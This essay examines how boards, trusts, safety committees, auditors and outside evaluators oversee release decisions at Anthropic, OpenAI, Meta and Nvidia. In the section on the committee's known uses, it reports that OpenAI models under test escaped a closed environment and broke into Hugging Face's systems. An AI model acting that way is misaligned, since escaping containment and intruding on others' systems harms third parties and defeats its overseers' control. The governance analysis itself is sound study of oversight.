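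OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and won by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on a narrower question, so a similar dispute there might be more orderly. Many of them own shares, which would give them similar reasons to support a popular chief executive. But Anthropic has recruited many people who worry about AI's dangers, and they might vote with the trust if the dispute were about safety.

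*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see what it would take to change or dissolve the trust. The trust's power depends on choosing directors who will ask hard questions and replacing those who don't.

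### A capable board with little AI safety expertise

The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. Its other members are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and who joined the trust in October. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

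Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the last three fields well, but none of them has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, had made his career in AI safety, but he left the trust in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

The trust's choices for the board have similar backgrounds. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. The remaining outside director, Yasmin Razavi, is an investor at Spark Capital. Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the others may have to overrule, is the only director who has worked as an AI researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety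 body, and its members' careers support that view.

A board like this has strengths. Narasimhan has had to decide whether a drug was safe enough to sell when the trials left some doubt, a decision closer to a model release than most executives have faced. Bernanke has dealt with bankers whose risk-taking endangered everyone else. Neither would need to understand a training method to notice that a chief executive was avoiding a question. But in a dispute about what a safety test showed, these directors would have to rely on the technical judgement of Anthropic's own staff or outside advisers.

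The trustees may also lack independence. The founders helped to select the first trustees, and trustees now choose their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its founders, even without any shares, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient with the company.

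Anthropic defends the design by arguing that investors may press a company to take risks with a dangerous technology and, in a filing quoted by KSL, that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth from the company, which weakens their financial motive to put profit first. The founders' share expires once fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. The trust would then have the most power in board elections, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

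Investors have done well from other companies whose founders kept control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on keeping control, so their companies might have done well anyway. Share returns also don't measure harm to the public, the risk Anthropic says its structure exists to manage.

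### Meta's virtual-reality bet

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but controls roughly 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The board could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his majority to remove the directors and elect new ones.

Zuckerberg's largest bet before AI was that headsets and glasses would replace the smartphone as the main way people use computers. Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes these products, lost about $84 billion from 2020 through 2025, with annual losses rising from $6.6 billion to $19.2 billion. The bet was technical as well as commercial, because it depended on whether engineers could make displays, batteries and chips small and cheap enough for people to wear all day.

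Meta's directors and investors could see the losses at Reality Labs growing, because the company has published them every quarter since early 2022. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter owned Meta shares, published a letter urging Zuckerberg to limit spending on the division to $5 billion a year. Days later Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Zuckerberg responded by cutting more than 20,000 jobs across the company, but Reality Labs lost more in 2023 than in 2022.

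The same control has also protected good decisions. In 2006 Zuckerberg refused Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook, although several people around him wanted to sell. The investment in glasses may partly pay off too, since Meta's smart glasses have sold much better than its headsets. Founder control keeps a company following the founder's judgement for longer, whether that judgement is good or bad, and the board can do little to tell which it is in time.

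Anthropic's founders have less power than Zuckerberg because there are seven of them and they can't elect most of the board. But anyone who buys Anthropic shares gets about as little say as a Meta shareholder.

### Nvidia brings back its chief executive

Jensen Huang had no such protection at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He owned less than 4% of its shares, each carrying one vote. He resigned in November 2026 after reports about personal relationships, including one with a businesswoman whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset. On November 17 the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board did not intend to bring him back. According to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, the directors voted unanimously six days later to reinstate him.

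Pressure for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive came from three sources. Investors had sold the shares heavily, and the price was about 48% below its October peak before Nvidia announced his return. It then rose 33% to $165.57, which, with roughly 24 billion shares, added about $1 trillion to the company's value in a morning. Employees and well-known technology founders signed a petition for him. President Trump lobbied for him, then said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

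Trump likes to take credit, so we can't tell from his account who made the decision. The board confirmed only that it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that Huang posed no security risk. That input was new and relevant, because directors can't investigate foreign spies themselves. But it came from an administration whose president wanted Huang back. Congressional committees and Nvidia's own investigators were also still working, and a director could reasonably have asked to wait for the investigators to finish. Delaware's business judgment rule would almost certainly have protected the board either way.

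Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in technology thought the board had made a huge mistake except the directors, who "are not in tech". This was unfair, because Jones once ran Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, and John Dabiri, an engineering professor, has been a director since 2020, according to *Board & Leadership*, a guide to Nvidia's leaders. But the board had lost some of its scientific expertise. Persis Drell, a Stanford engineering professor, left in January (*Stanford professor Persis Drell steps down from Nvidia’s board of directors*, TechCentral.ie, 2026), and a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs joined in July (Nvidia, 2026).

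Bloomberg's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026) identified a more serious weakness ten months before the crisis. Colette Kress, the finance chief, stepped in when Huang resigned, but investors plainly didn't see her as a lasting replacement. The board legally had a choice, but years without a clear successor had made the alternative to Huang look very damaging. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, said that the board "had no choice".

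### What an expert director could have changed

OpenAI's board already had an AI expert, Sutskever, who made Altman's dismissal possible. But he also worked for the company and led researchers who wanted Altman back, and he reversed his position within three days. An outside AI expert with no job at OpenAI might have held firm for longer. They could also have asked months earlier which safety approvals GPT-4 had received and checked the answer with the engineers. But another expert vote for the dismissal would not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to all of OpenAI's employees the following Monday.

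An expert could make the most difference at Anthropic. If the trust appointed an AI safety specialist to its empty board seat, it would fill a gap in the board's knowledge and have four directors instead of three. The specialist could question a safety test without relying on Amodei's reading of it. But the specialist would have to persuade all three of Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan to stop a release that Amodei and the founders' directors supported.

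An expert at Meta can try to persuade Zuckerberg but can't overrule him. John Carmack, a celebrated programmer and former technology chief of the headset maker Oculus, advised Meta on virtual reality until December 2022. He believed in the technology but thought the company was wasting much of its effort. In his farewell note, he wrote that he had a voice at the highest levels but was "evidently not persuasive enough". A board seat would have given him a vote, but Zuckerberg didn't need that vote to get his way. Resigning from the board would, however, have been more public.

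Nvidia's directors had to decide whether Huang was a security risk, and knowing how to design a chip would not have helped them. Technical directors could have helped much earlier by getting to know the company's senior engineers and judging which of them could run it, but that takes years and could not be done in the six days the board had.

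## Technical seats, observers and safety committees

A company that wants technical advice in its boardroom can make a specialist a full director, invite one to observe without a vote, put a few on a committee or consult an outside panel. These arrangements give specialists very different amounts of information and power. OpenAI has one of the strongest on paper, a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair has testified that it formally asked for delays twice, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

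### Four kinds of seat

Practice varies between companies, but under Delaware law the four arrangements usually work like this:

| Seat | Information | Vote | Legal duties | Who can remove the member | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting expert director | All board papers, and company records on request | One among about 11 | Care and loyalty to the company | Shareholders, or whoever else elects directors | Other directors outvote the expert, or defer and stop asking questions |
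| Board observer | Board papers, except what the company withholds | None | Mainly those in a contract | Usually whoever appointed the observer | The company sends the observer out for the sensitive part |
| Committee with specialist members | Detailed briefings on one area | On committee decisions, if the specialist is a director | A director's duties, or a contract's for non-directors | The board | The committee lacks staff, or the full board overrides it |
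| Outside advisory panel | Whatever the company shares | Usually none | Mainly those in a contract | Usually the company | The company ignores the panel or closes it |

An expert is most secure as a voting director, because the other directors can't remove an expert they find tiresome, although they can leave that person off the next list of nominees. The expert also takes on more legal risk. In 2004 a Delaware court held a director of Emerging Communications, a telephone company, personally liable for approving a buyout at an unfair price. He was an investment specialist in the industry and had strong reason to believe the price was too low. Most of the other outside directors, who knew less, didn't have to pay.

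Observers carry much less legal risk than directors because they have much less power. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that investors in Tibet Pharmaceuticals could not sue two board observers as if they were directors. The observers couldn't vote, shareholders couldn't remove them, and their loyalty was to the firm that had placed them. Observers can still influence a board by asking good questions, though nobody is required to answer them.

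Only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers. An advisory committee can also include employees or outsiders, so a company can easily fill one with specialists, but the committee can't make decisions for the board.

In the hypothetical $6 billion chip purchase, an expert director could have demanded the research team's original memo and voted against the plan. An observer could have asked how large the experiments were. A safety committee might never have seen the plan, and an outside panel would probably have learned about it from the news.

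### Google's council and other outside panels

Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and planned four meetings a year. Two appointments were controversial, and employees petitioned to remove those members. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, publicly resigned. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Axon paused the project amid the resignations, so the members seem to have had more influence by leaving than by giving advice.

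*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses these cases to set out five choices a company has to make about an ethics board: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, whether its decisions are binding and what resources it gets.

Choosing between an external and an internal panel involves a trade-off between independence and information. An external panel can be a separate legal entity with a contract that binds the company to its decisions, and its members have less to fear from management, but they take longer to learn what is going on inside the company. Employees on an internal panel hear more, but management can disband the panel, and they may suffer for giving unwelcome advice.

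Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it through a trust. It was the only panel Schuett and colleagues found whose decisions were binding. Even so, a company that ignores a binding decision faces at worst a claim for breach of contract.

To protect a panel's independence, Schuett and colleagues suggest letting members choose their successors and barring the company from removing members because of what they decide. They also recommend having people with enough time and expertise choose the first members, which might have saved Google's council.

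Time and pay limit what a panel can do. Axon paid panel members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two official meetings a year. The total of $15,000 is less than a twentieth of what the average S&P 500 director earned in 2025. A panel on those terms can comment on a policy but can't check whether engineers tested a model properly.

### OpenAI's committee gains a veto

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after Jan Leike, a leader of its long-term safety research, resigned and accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The first members included four directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of security (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

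Six of the nine committee members worked for the company, including the chief executive, whose decisions the committee would review. The employees knew a great deal about the models, but the other five would have had to criticise their own departments in front of their boss.

In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. The Decoder wrote that the committee held the power to delay a release "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone.

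The attorneys general of California and Delaware clarified the committee's powers in October 2025. Because a charity controlled OpenAI's business, they could have challenged the plan to turn it into a public benefit corporation. In return for not objecting, the California Attorney General (2025) obtained a signed memorandum confirming that the committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds for release.

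Schuett and colleagues thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal panel's decisions legally binding. OpenAI's structure offers a way around this because the committee belongs to the non-profit foundation, which is legally separate from the business and can sign a contract with it. The memorandum requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over what the business does on safety and security.

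The memorandum also says the company's charter must require the directors of the business to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This addresses the problem that large banks had before 2008, when shareholders could gain from risks whose losses fell on other people. A director who approved a dangerous release because it would raise revenue would violate the charter.

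It is less clear who would enforce these promises. If the business ignored the committee, the foundation would have to act against a company that most of the foundation's directors also help to run. California could sue OpenAI over the memorandum, but it would first have to learn that something had gone wrong. The contract itself isn't public, so outsiders can't see how it defines "safety and security", though a $40 billion data centre deal would presumably fall outside the definition.

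### Known uses of the committee's powers

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, that some of those requests had also delayed a model, and that nobody had pushed back.

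The testimony appears in a September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers from two advocacy organisations that consider OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public. The group counts the two delays in OpenAI's favour. Actual delays are better evidence of power than anything in a charter, but how much they show depends on how long they lasted and what OpenAI changed in the meantime, and neither is public. The lack of pushback might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asks little of them.

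A committee can delay a model's release by asking questions, and these delays may matter as much as formal ones. If the committee refuses to finish its review until it has the data, managers have a strong reason to supply it. The committee can also slow the release without first proving that the model is dangerous.

The committee's part in OpenAI's most serious known safety failure is much less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

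These models harmed another company before OpenAI had released them, so a veto over releases would have come too late. But the committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, and it could have asked about the warning signs if it had known of them. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about them. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

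OpenAI made two more large safety decisions that summer. It paused some training for two weeks, and it decided that Astra, the first model it rated as having "Critical" abilities in cyberattacks, had strong enough safeguards for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) explain these decisions in detail, but neither mentions the committee. The committee may well have reviewed both decisions, but if so, OpenAI passed up an easy chance to show that its oversight works.

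The committee may be quiet because it lacks staff. Its members work part-time and, as The Decoder reported in 2024, senior managers brief them on safety evaluations, so the same problems that can arise between a research memo and a board vote can arise here. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the business, though it has hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization".

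The foundation could fix this without anyone's permission. Under the memorandum, the business must provide, free of charge, the staff and other resources that the foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. Two or three engineers who reported to Kolter could read test results before managers summarised them. They would still need protection if they later wanted to return to their old jobs.

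### Paul Christiano's two roles

After the restructuring, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, would not sit on the business's board. OpenAI was slow to find a second such director. In July 2026 it added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

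In September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training models on human judgements of their answers. He later founded a research organisation and worked on testing advanced models for the American government. He is keeping his government post but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

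In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that these are rough personal estimates. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable, and he wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices.

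His power depends on which body is deciding. As a foundation director, he can vote on who sits on the business's board and on any change to its mission. As a committee member, he can vote to delay or halt a release. At the business he is only an observer, so he has no vote on a compute contract or on Altman's pay or dismissal.

If the four earlier members have all stayed, the committee now has five. Kolter and Christiano, its two AI researchers, would need one more vote to stop a release. It would have to come from D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman, who also sit on the board of the business and so have duties to both organisations. That seems a reasonable requirement for a decision that could cost billions of dollars, but it means the researchers will lose if the other three side with management.

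Kolter also has no vote at the business, but the memorandum guarantees him access to all of the business's board and committee meetings, the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about AI safety. The guarantee covers only the safety committee's chair, so OpenAI could probably withdraw Christiano's observer seat more easily than Kolter's access.

There is a good argument for keeping both men off the board of the business. Directors who helped approve a launch date and a sales forecast would find it harder to delay the launch a month later. But without board seats, the two men can't vote on earlier decisions that make a delay expensive, such as a promise to deliver a model to a large customer by a fixed date. As observers, they can at least see these decisions coming and warn the directors.

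### What 12 developers have promised

OpenAI is unusual in having such a committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies in which 12 AI developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It reported board-level oversight by a risk committee at only three of them, and that is a lenient count.

The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored each policy on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy could get 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each. A score of 10% means the policy barely mentions the subject, 50% means it covers the subject with important gaps, and 90% means it covers the subject in comprehensive detail. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher proposed the scores for governance,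 and two others checked them for consistency.

On board-level oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90%. Anthropic came third with 25% because its board approved the policy and received reports on models' abilities and safeguards but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. By a strict count, only two of the 12 policies gave a board or its risk committee a clear role in these decisions.

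The scores measure what companies have written down, which can differ a lot from what they do. Naver got 90% for giving the final decision to its board or risk committee, but its policy scored only 10% overall, the second-lowest total. Stelling and colleagues scored only the policies, so a company whose board discusses safety every month would get no credit for those discussions if its policy didn't mention them.

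OpenAI's own score of 90% is based on an outdated policy. The policy dates from April 2025 and describes the safety committee as part of "the OpenAI Board of Directors". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated it by September 2026 to show that the committee now belongs to the foundation and can halt a release. OpenAI's actual rules on this subject are therefore stronger than the ones it was scored on.

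Anthropic now has a safety and risk committee, but the study's score doesn't reflect this because the researchers assessed a policy from May 2025. Putting Dario Amodei, the chief executive and the board's only AI researcher, on the committee would repeat the arrangement OpenAI abandoned in 2024. A safety researcher appointed to the board's empty seat could do more good on the committee.

### Should the law require a seat?

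Few companies have given specialists this much power voluntarily, so lawmakers could require it. American regulators have tried or proposed rules on named experts in accounting, banking and cybersecurity. The results suggest that such rules quickly change what companies disclose but have less effect on how well boards oversee risk.

The accounting rule came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A listed company must say whether its audit committee has a financial expert and, if not, explain why. It doesn't have to appoint one, but nearly every large company now names at least one. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition based on accounting experience. After companies objected, it also accepted people who had supervised accountants, which let many former chief executives qualify.

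That change probably weakened the rule. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) studied 702 appointments to audit committees from before the rule took effect. Share prices rose when the new member had accounting expertise, but showed no clear reaction when the member would have met only the broader definition. This suggests that the broader definition counted people whose expertise added little, though investors' reactions don't prove that accountants prevent fraud.

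Banks face a stricter requirement. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large American bank holding companies to have a risk committee that includes someone with experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The rule originally applied to listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that the committees can still be working well, because a good one helps a bank take the right amount of risk, which may be more than it took before. That offers little reassurance about AI, where outsiders would bear much of the harm.

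Silicon Valley Bank had a legally required risk committee when it collapsed in March 2023, but the committee did not ensure that directors were well informed. The bank had gone about eight months of the previous year without a chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve's review found that the directors had not received adequate information from management and had not held managers accountable for the bank's risks.

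In March 2022 the SEC proposed requiring listed companies to name any directors with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise. Critics said this would push companies to recruit directors from a small pool of candidates, and that managers do most of the work of protecting a company's systems. The SEC dropped the idea in July 2023. Companies must instead describe how their boards oversee cyber risk and what relevant expertise their managers have.

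Companies had already responded to the pressure by describing more of their directors as cybersecurity experts, sometimes overstating their expertise. An AI rule that covered every listed company would probably have a similar effect, and companies would describe directors who had taken only a weekend course as AI experts in their filings. Restaurant chains and insurers would also compete with the companies that most need real specialists for the few available.

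A rule for the developers of the most advanced models would be easier to justify. If each of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied needed three experts, they would have to find 36 people. That seems achievable, though conflicts of interest would rule out many of the best-known candidates. The rule would have to define experts by work they had done themselves, such as building or testing a large model within the past five years, and exclude people who had only supervised it.

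Even then, 36 well-qualified directors could have no staff, no access to engineers and no way to delay a release. Regulators could learn more by making developers disclose how they use their safety committees. OpenAI's business has already promised California that it will report publicly on its mission at least once a year. That report could state how many releases the committee delayed, for how long, and what the company changed before releasing each model.

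## Independent checks and the power to pause

A board can send its own people to find out what managers have left out, and it can decide in advance what would delay a release. Anthropic lets outsiders examine its work more closely than most companies do. But under its safety policy, the chief executive and one other official normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the board learns of the decision afterwards. Even a board with clear authority to delay a release may find that the company can't afford to wait.

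### Internal auditors

Most listed companies have an internal audit team, which checks whether their controls work. The team reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, so its head can give directors bad news without asking the chief executive first. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI developers should have such a team too, and found no public evidence that any did. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside checks mostly covered particular models. They saw little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers followed their own safety policies.

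At an AI developer, researchers build the model, and the safety team tests it, advises the researchers and challenges their conclusions. Auditors, who do neither job, check whether the board should trust the safety team's methods. If the head of safety reports that a model can't help an amateur attack a power grid, the head of audit might add that the testers worked for the group that wanted to release the model.

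Schuett suggests that auditors look for dangerous abilities the company never tested for, and sit in on discussions of test results to challenge interpretations that suit the company. They could also interview staff to learn whether the company follows its safety policy or only appears to. An engineer whose manager had threatened to fire them for raising a concern could take the concern to the auditors, who could report it to the board.

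In the hypothetical $6 billion chip purchase, an auditor could have compared the 12-page research memo with the eight-page committee paper and noticed that the researcher's objection and the $300 million test were missing from the paper. The auditor wouldn't have needed to know whether the training method would work. But auditors normally follow a plan that the board approves months ahead, so directors would have had to include papers on technical bets in that plan before the chip purchase came up.

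The board also has to choose what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and activity logs) and of governance, which covers who approves a release and how warnings reach the company's leaders. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it also costs the most, delays releases the most and goes out of date fastest. Major models have come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who examined one model a year would miss two or three others. A governance audit is cheaper and its findings last longer. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a governance auditor at the company might have asked who had to be told about suspicious activity during a test.

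Auditors can't warn the board about a danger that nobody has thought to test for. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, so a developer could train auditors in AI, train AI specialists in auditing, or hire an experienced head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The studies Schuett reviews from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and none of the studies covers AI developers.

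### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, now have Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

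Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because METR is there by invitation and lacks the legal authority of bank examiners. But METR has already criticised Anthropic, finding in May that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the wording and lack of detail in its questions.

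METR later reviewed the same section of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A director who can't test a model could still use either finding to ask management about a specific judgement.

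METR published that review on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, a new generation of models comes out in about that time. An evaluator already inside the company might work faster, but the board needs to hear from them before a release.

METR's findings reach directors mainly because METR publishes them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to consult the board when it chooses reviewers and to get approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The trust can also request a review itself. But reviewers may receive a risk report up to a week after the board does, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report, and that it may require this later.

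Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require the removal of information in certain categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust. Directors, however, are entitled to see what the company knows, so they could ask METR for the full version and an hour of discussion without managers present, though Anthropic's policy doesn't require such a meeting.

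Outside evaluation is spreading beyond Anthropic. METR has also investigated how AI agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). How much this helps boards will depend partly on the access evaluators get. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports.

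### How Anthropic decides to release a model

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises Anthropic's release process, which the company's October 2026 share-sale filing describes in general terms. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict who uses it or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk "helps oversee" model safety.

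The Responsible Scaling Policy, last revised in July, is more specific about who decides. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models, in four steps:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans can go ahead.
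4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.

Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trust gets regular briefings, but under these steps it and the board usually learn of a decision after management has made it.

The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve a risk report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. For example, Anthropic's management would need both approvals if tests showed that a new model could help criminals shut down hospital networks, and the company wanted to release it anyway because two rival models could do the same.

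Management's judgement largely determines whether that exception applies. Two bodies have to approve if the chief executive concludes that the danger is high but rivals are just as dangerous, while no vote is necessary if the conclusion is that the danger is low in itself. A chief executive who wanted to avoid a vote would therefore have a reason to conclude that the danger is low. There is no sign that this has happened at Anthropic, but the policy doesn't specify who settles a disagreement about which argument the company is making.

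Outside review depends partly on a similar judgement. It is compulsory when a report covers "highly capable" models and omits important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The second condition is a stronger check, because either the board or the trust can declare on its own that a report omits too much.

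Other rules give directors information that management might prefer to withhold. The board gets quarterly updates on employees' reports that the company may have broken the policy, and prompt notice if a confirmed violation creates a serious safety risk. At least one director can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board has authority over management, so it could order a delay at any time, but the policy doesn't require directors to decide anything before most releases. The board could require its safety committee to approve each release, as OpenAI's committee can insist on doing.

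### Sharma's three tests

Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards and has written a book about AI and boards, suggests three tests of whether a company could really stop a launch.

A company should first specify who has the authority to order a pause, what evidence triggers it, what has to change before work restarts and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record their reasons before the release. Anthropic's policy names the people who normally make the decision, but Sharma notes that investors still need to ask how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement.

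Sharma also wants the finance chief to estimate, before the board approves a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect the company, including its computing bills, promises to customers, cash and executives' pay. He chose 90 days as a stress test, and a real delay might be much shorter or longer.

The last test is whether managers who bypass the rules face consequences. Sharma recommends prompt reporting to a board committee, a plan to fix the problem and clear penalties. At Anthropic, outside shareholders would find it hard to help enforce the trust's terms, because an investor or group can sue under the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and keeps that stake until the case ends. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce it. Employees and directors are more likely than shareholders to notice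 a bypassed safeguard, so penalties written into executives' contracts would probably be more effective.

### A 90-day delay

Suppose an AI developer earns $5 billion a quarter from its existing models and spends the same amount running the company. It plans to launch a new model at the start of the fourth quarter and expects it to bring in $3 billion in extra revenue by the end of the year. It has rented $2.5 billion of computing capacity for the model's customers and must pay for it even if the model isn't ready.

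The company has $4 billion in cash, and its lenders can demand repayment if that falls below $2 billion. Its executives share $40 million in bonuses if annual revenue reaches $22 billion. Three weeks before the launch, the safety team asks for another 90 days.

| | Launch on time | Delay 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing models | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Revenue from the new model | $3 billion | $0 |
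| Computing for the new model | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Other costs | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Cash at the end of the quarter | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Revenue for the year | $23 billion | $20 billion |
| Executive bonuses | $40 million | $0 |

The delay costs $3 billion in revenue. The company pays the computing bill either way, but without the new revenue, that bill pushes its cash below the minimum its lenders require. Directors who vote for the delay could therefore put the company at risk. The people advising them would also lose $40 million.

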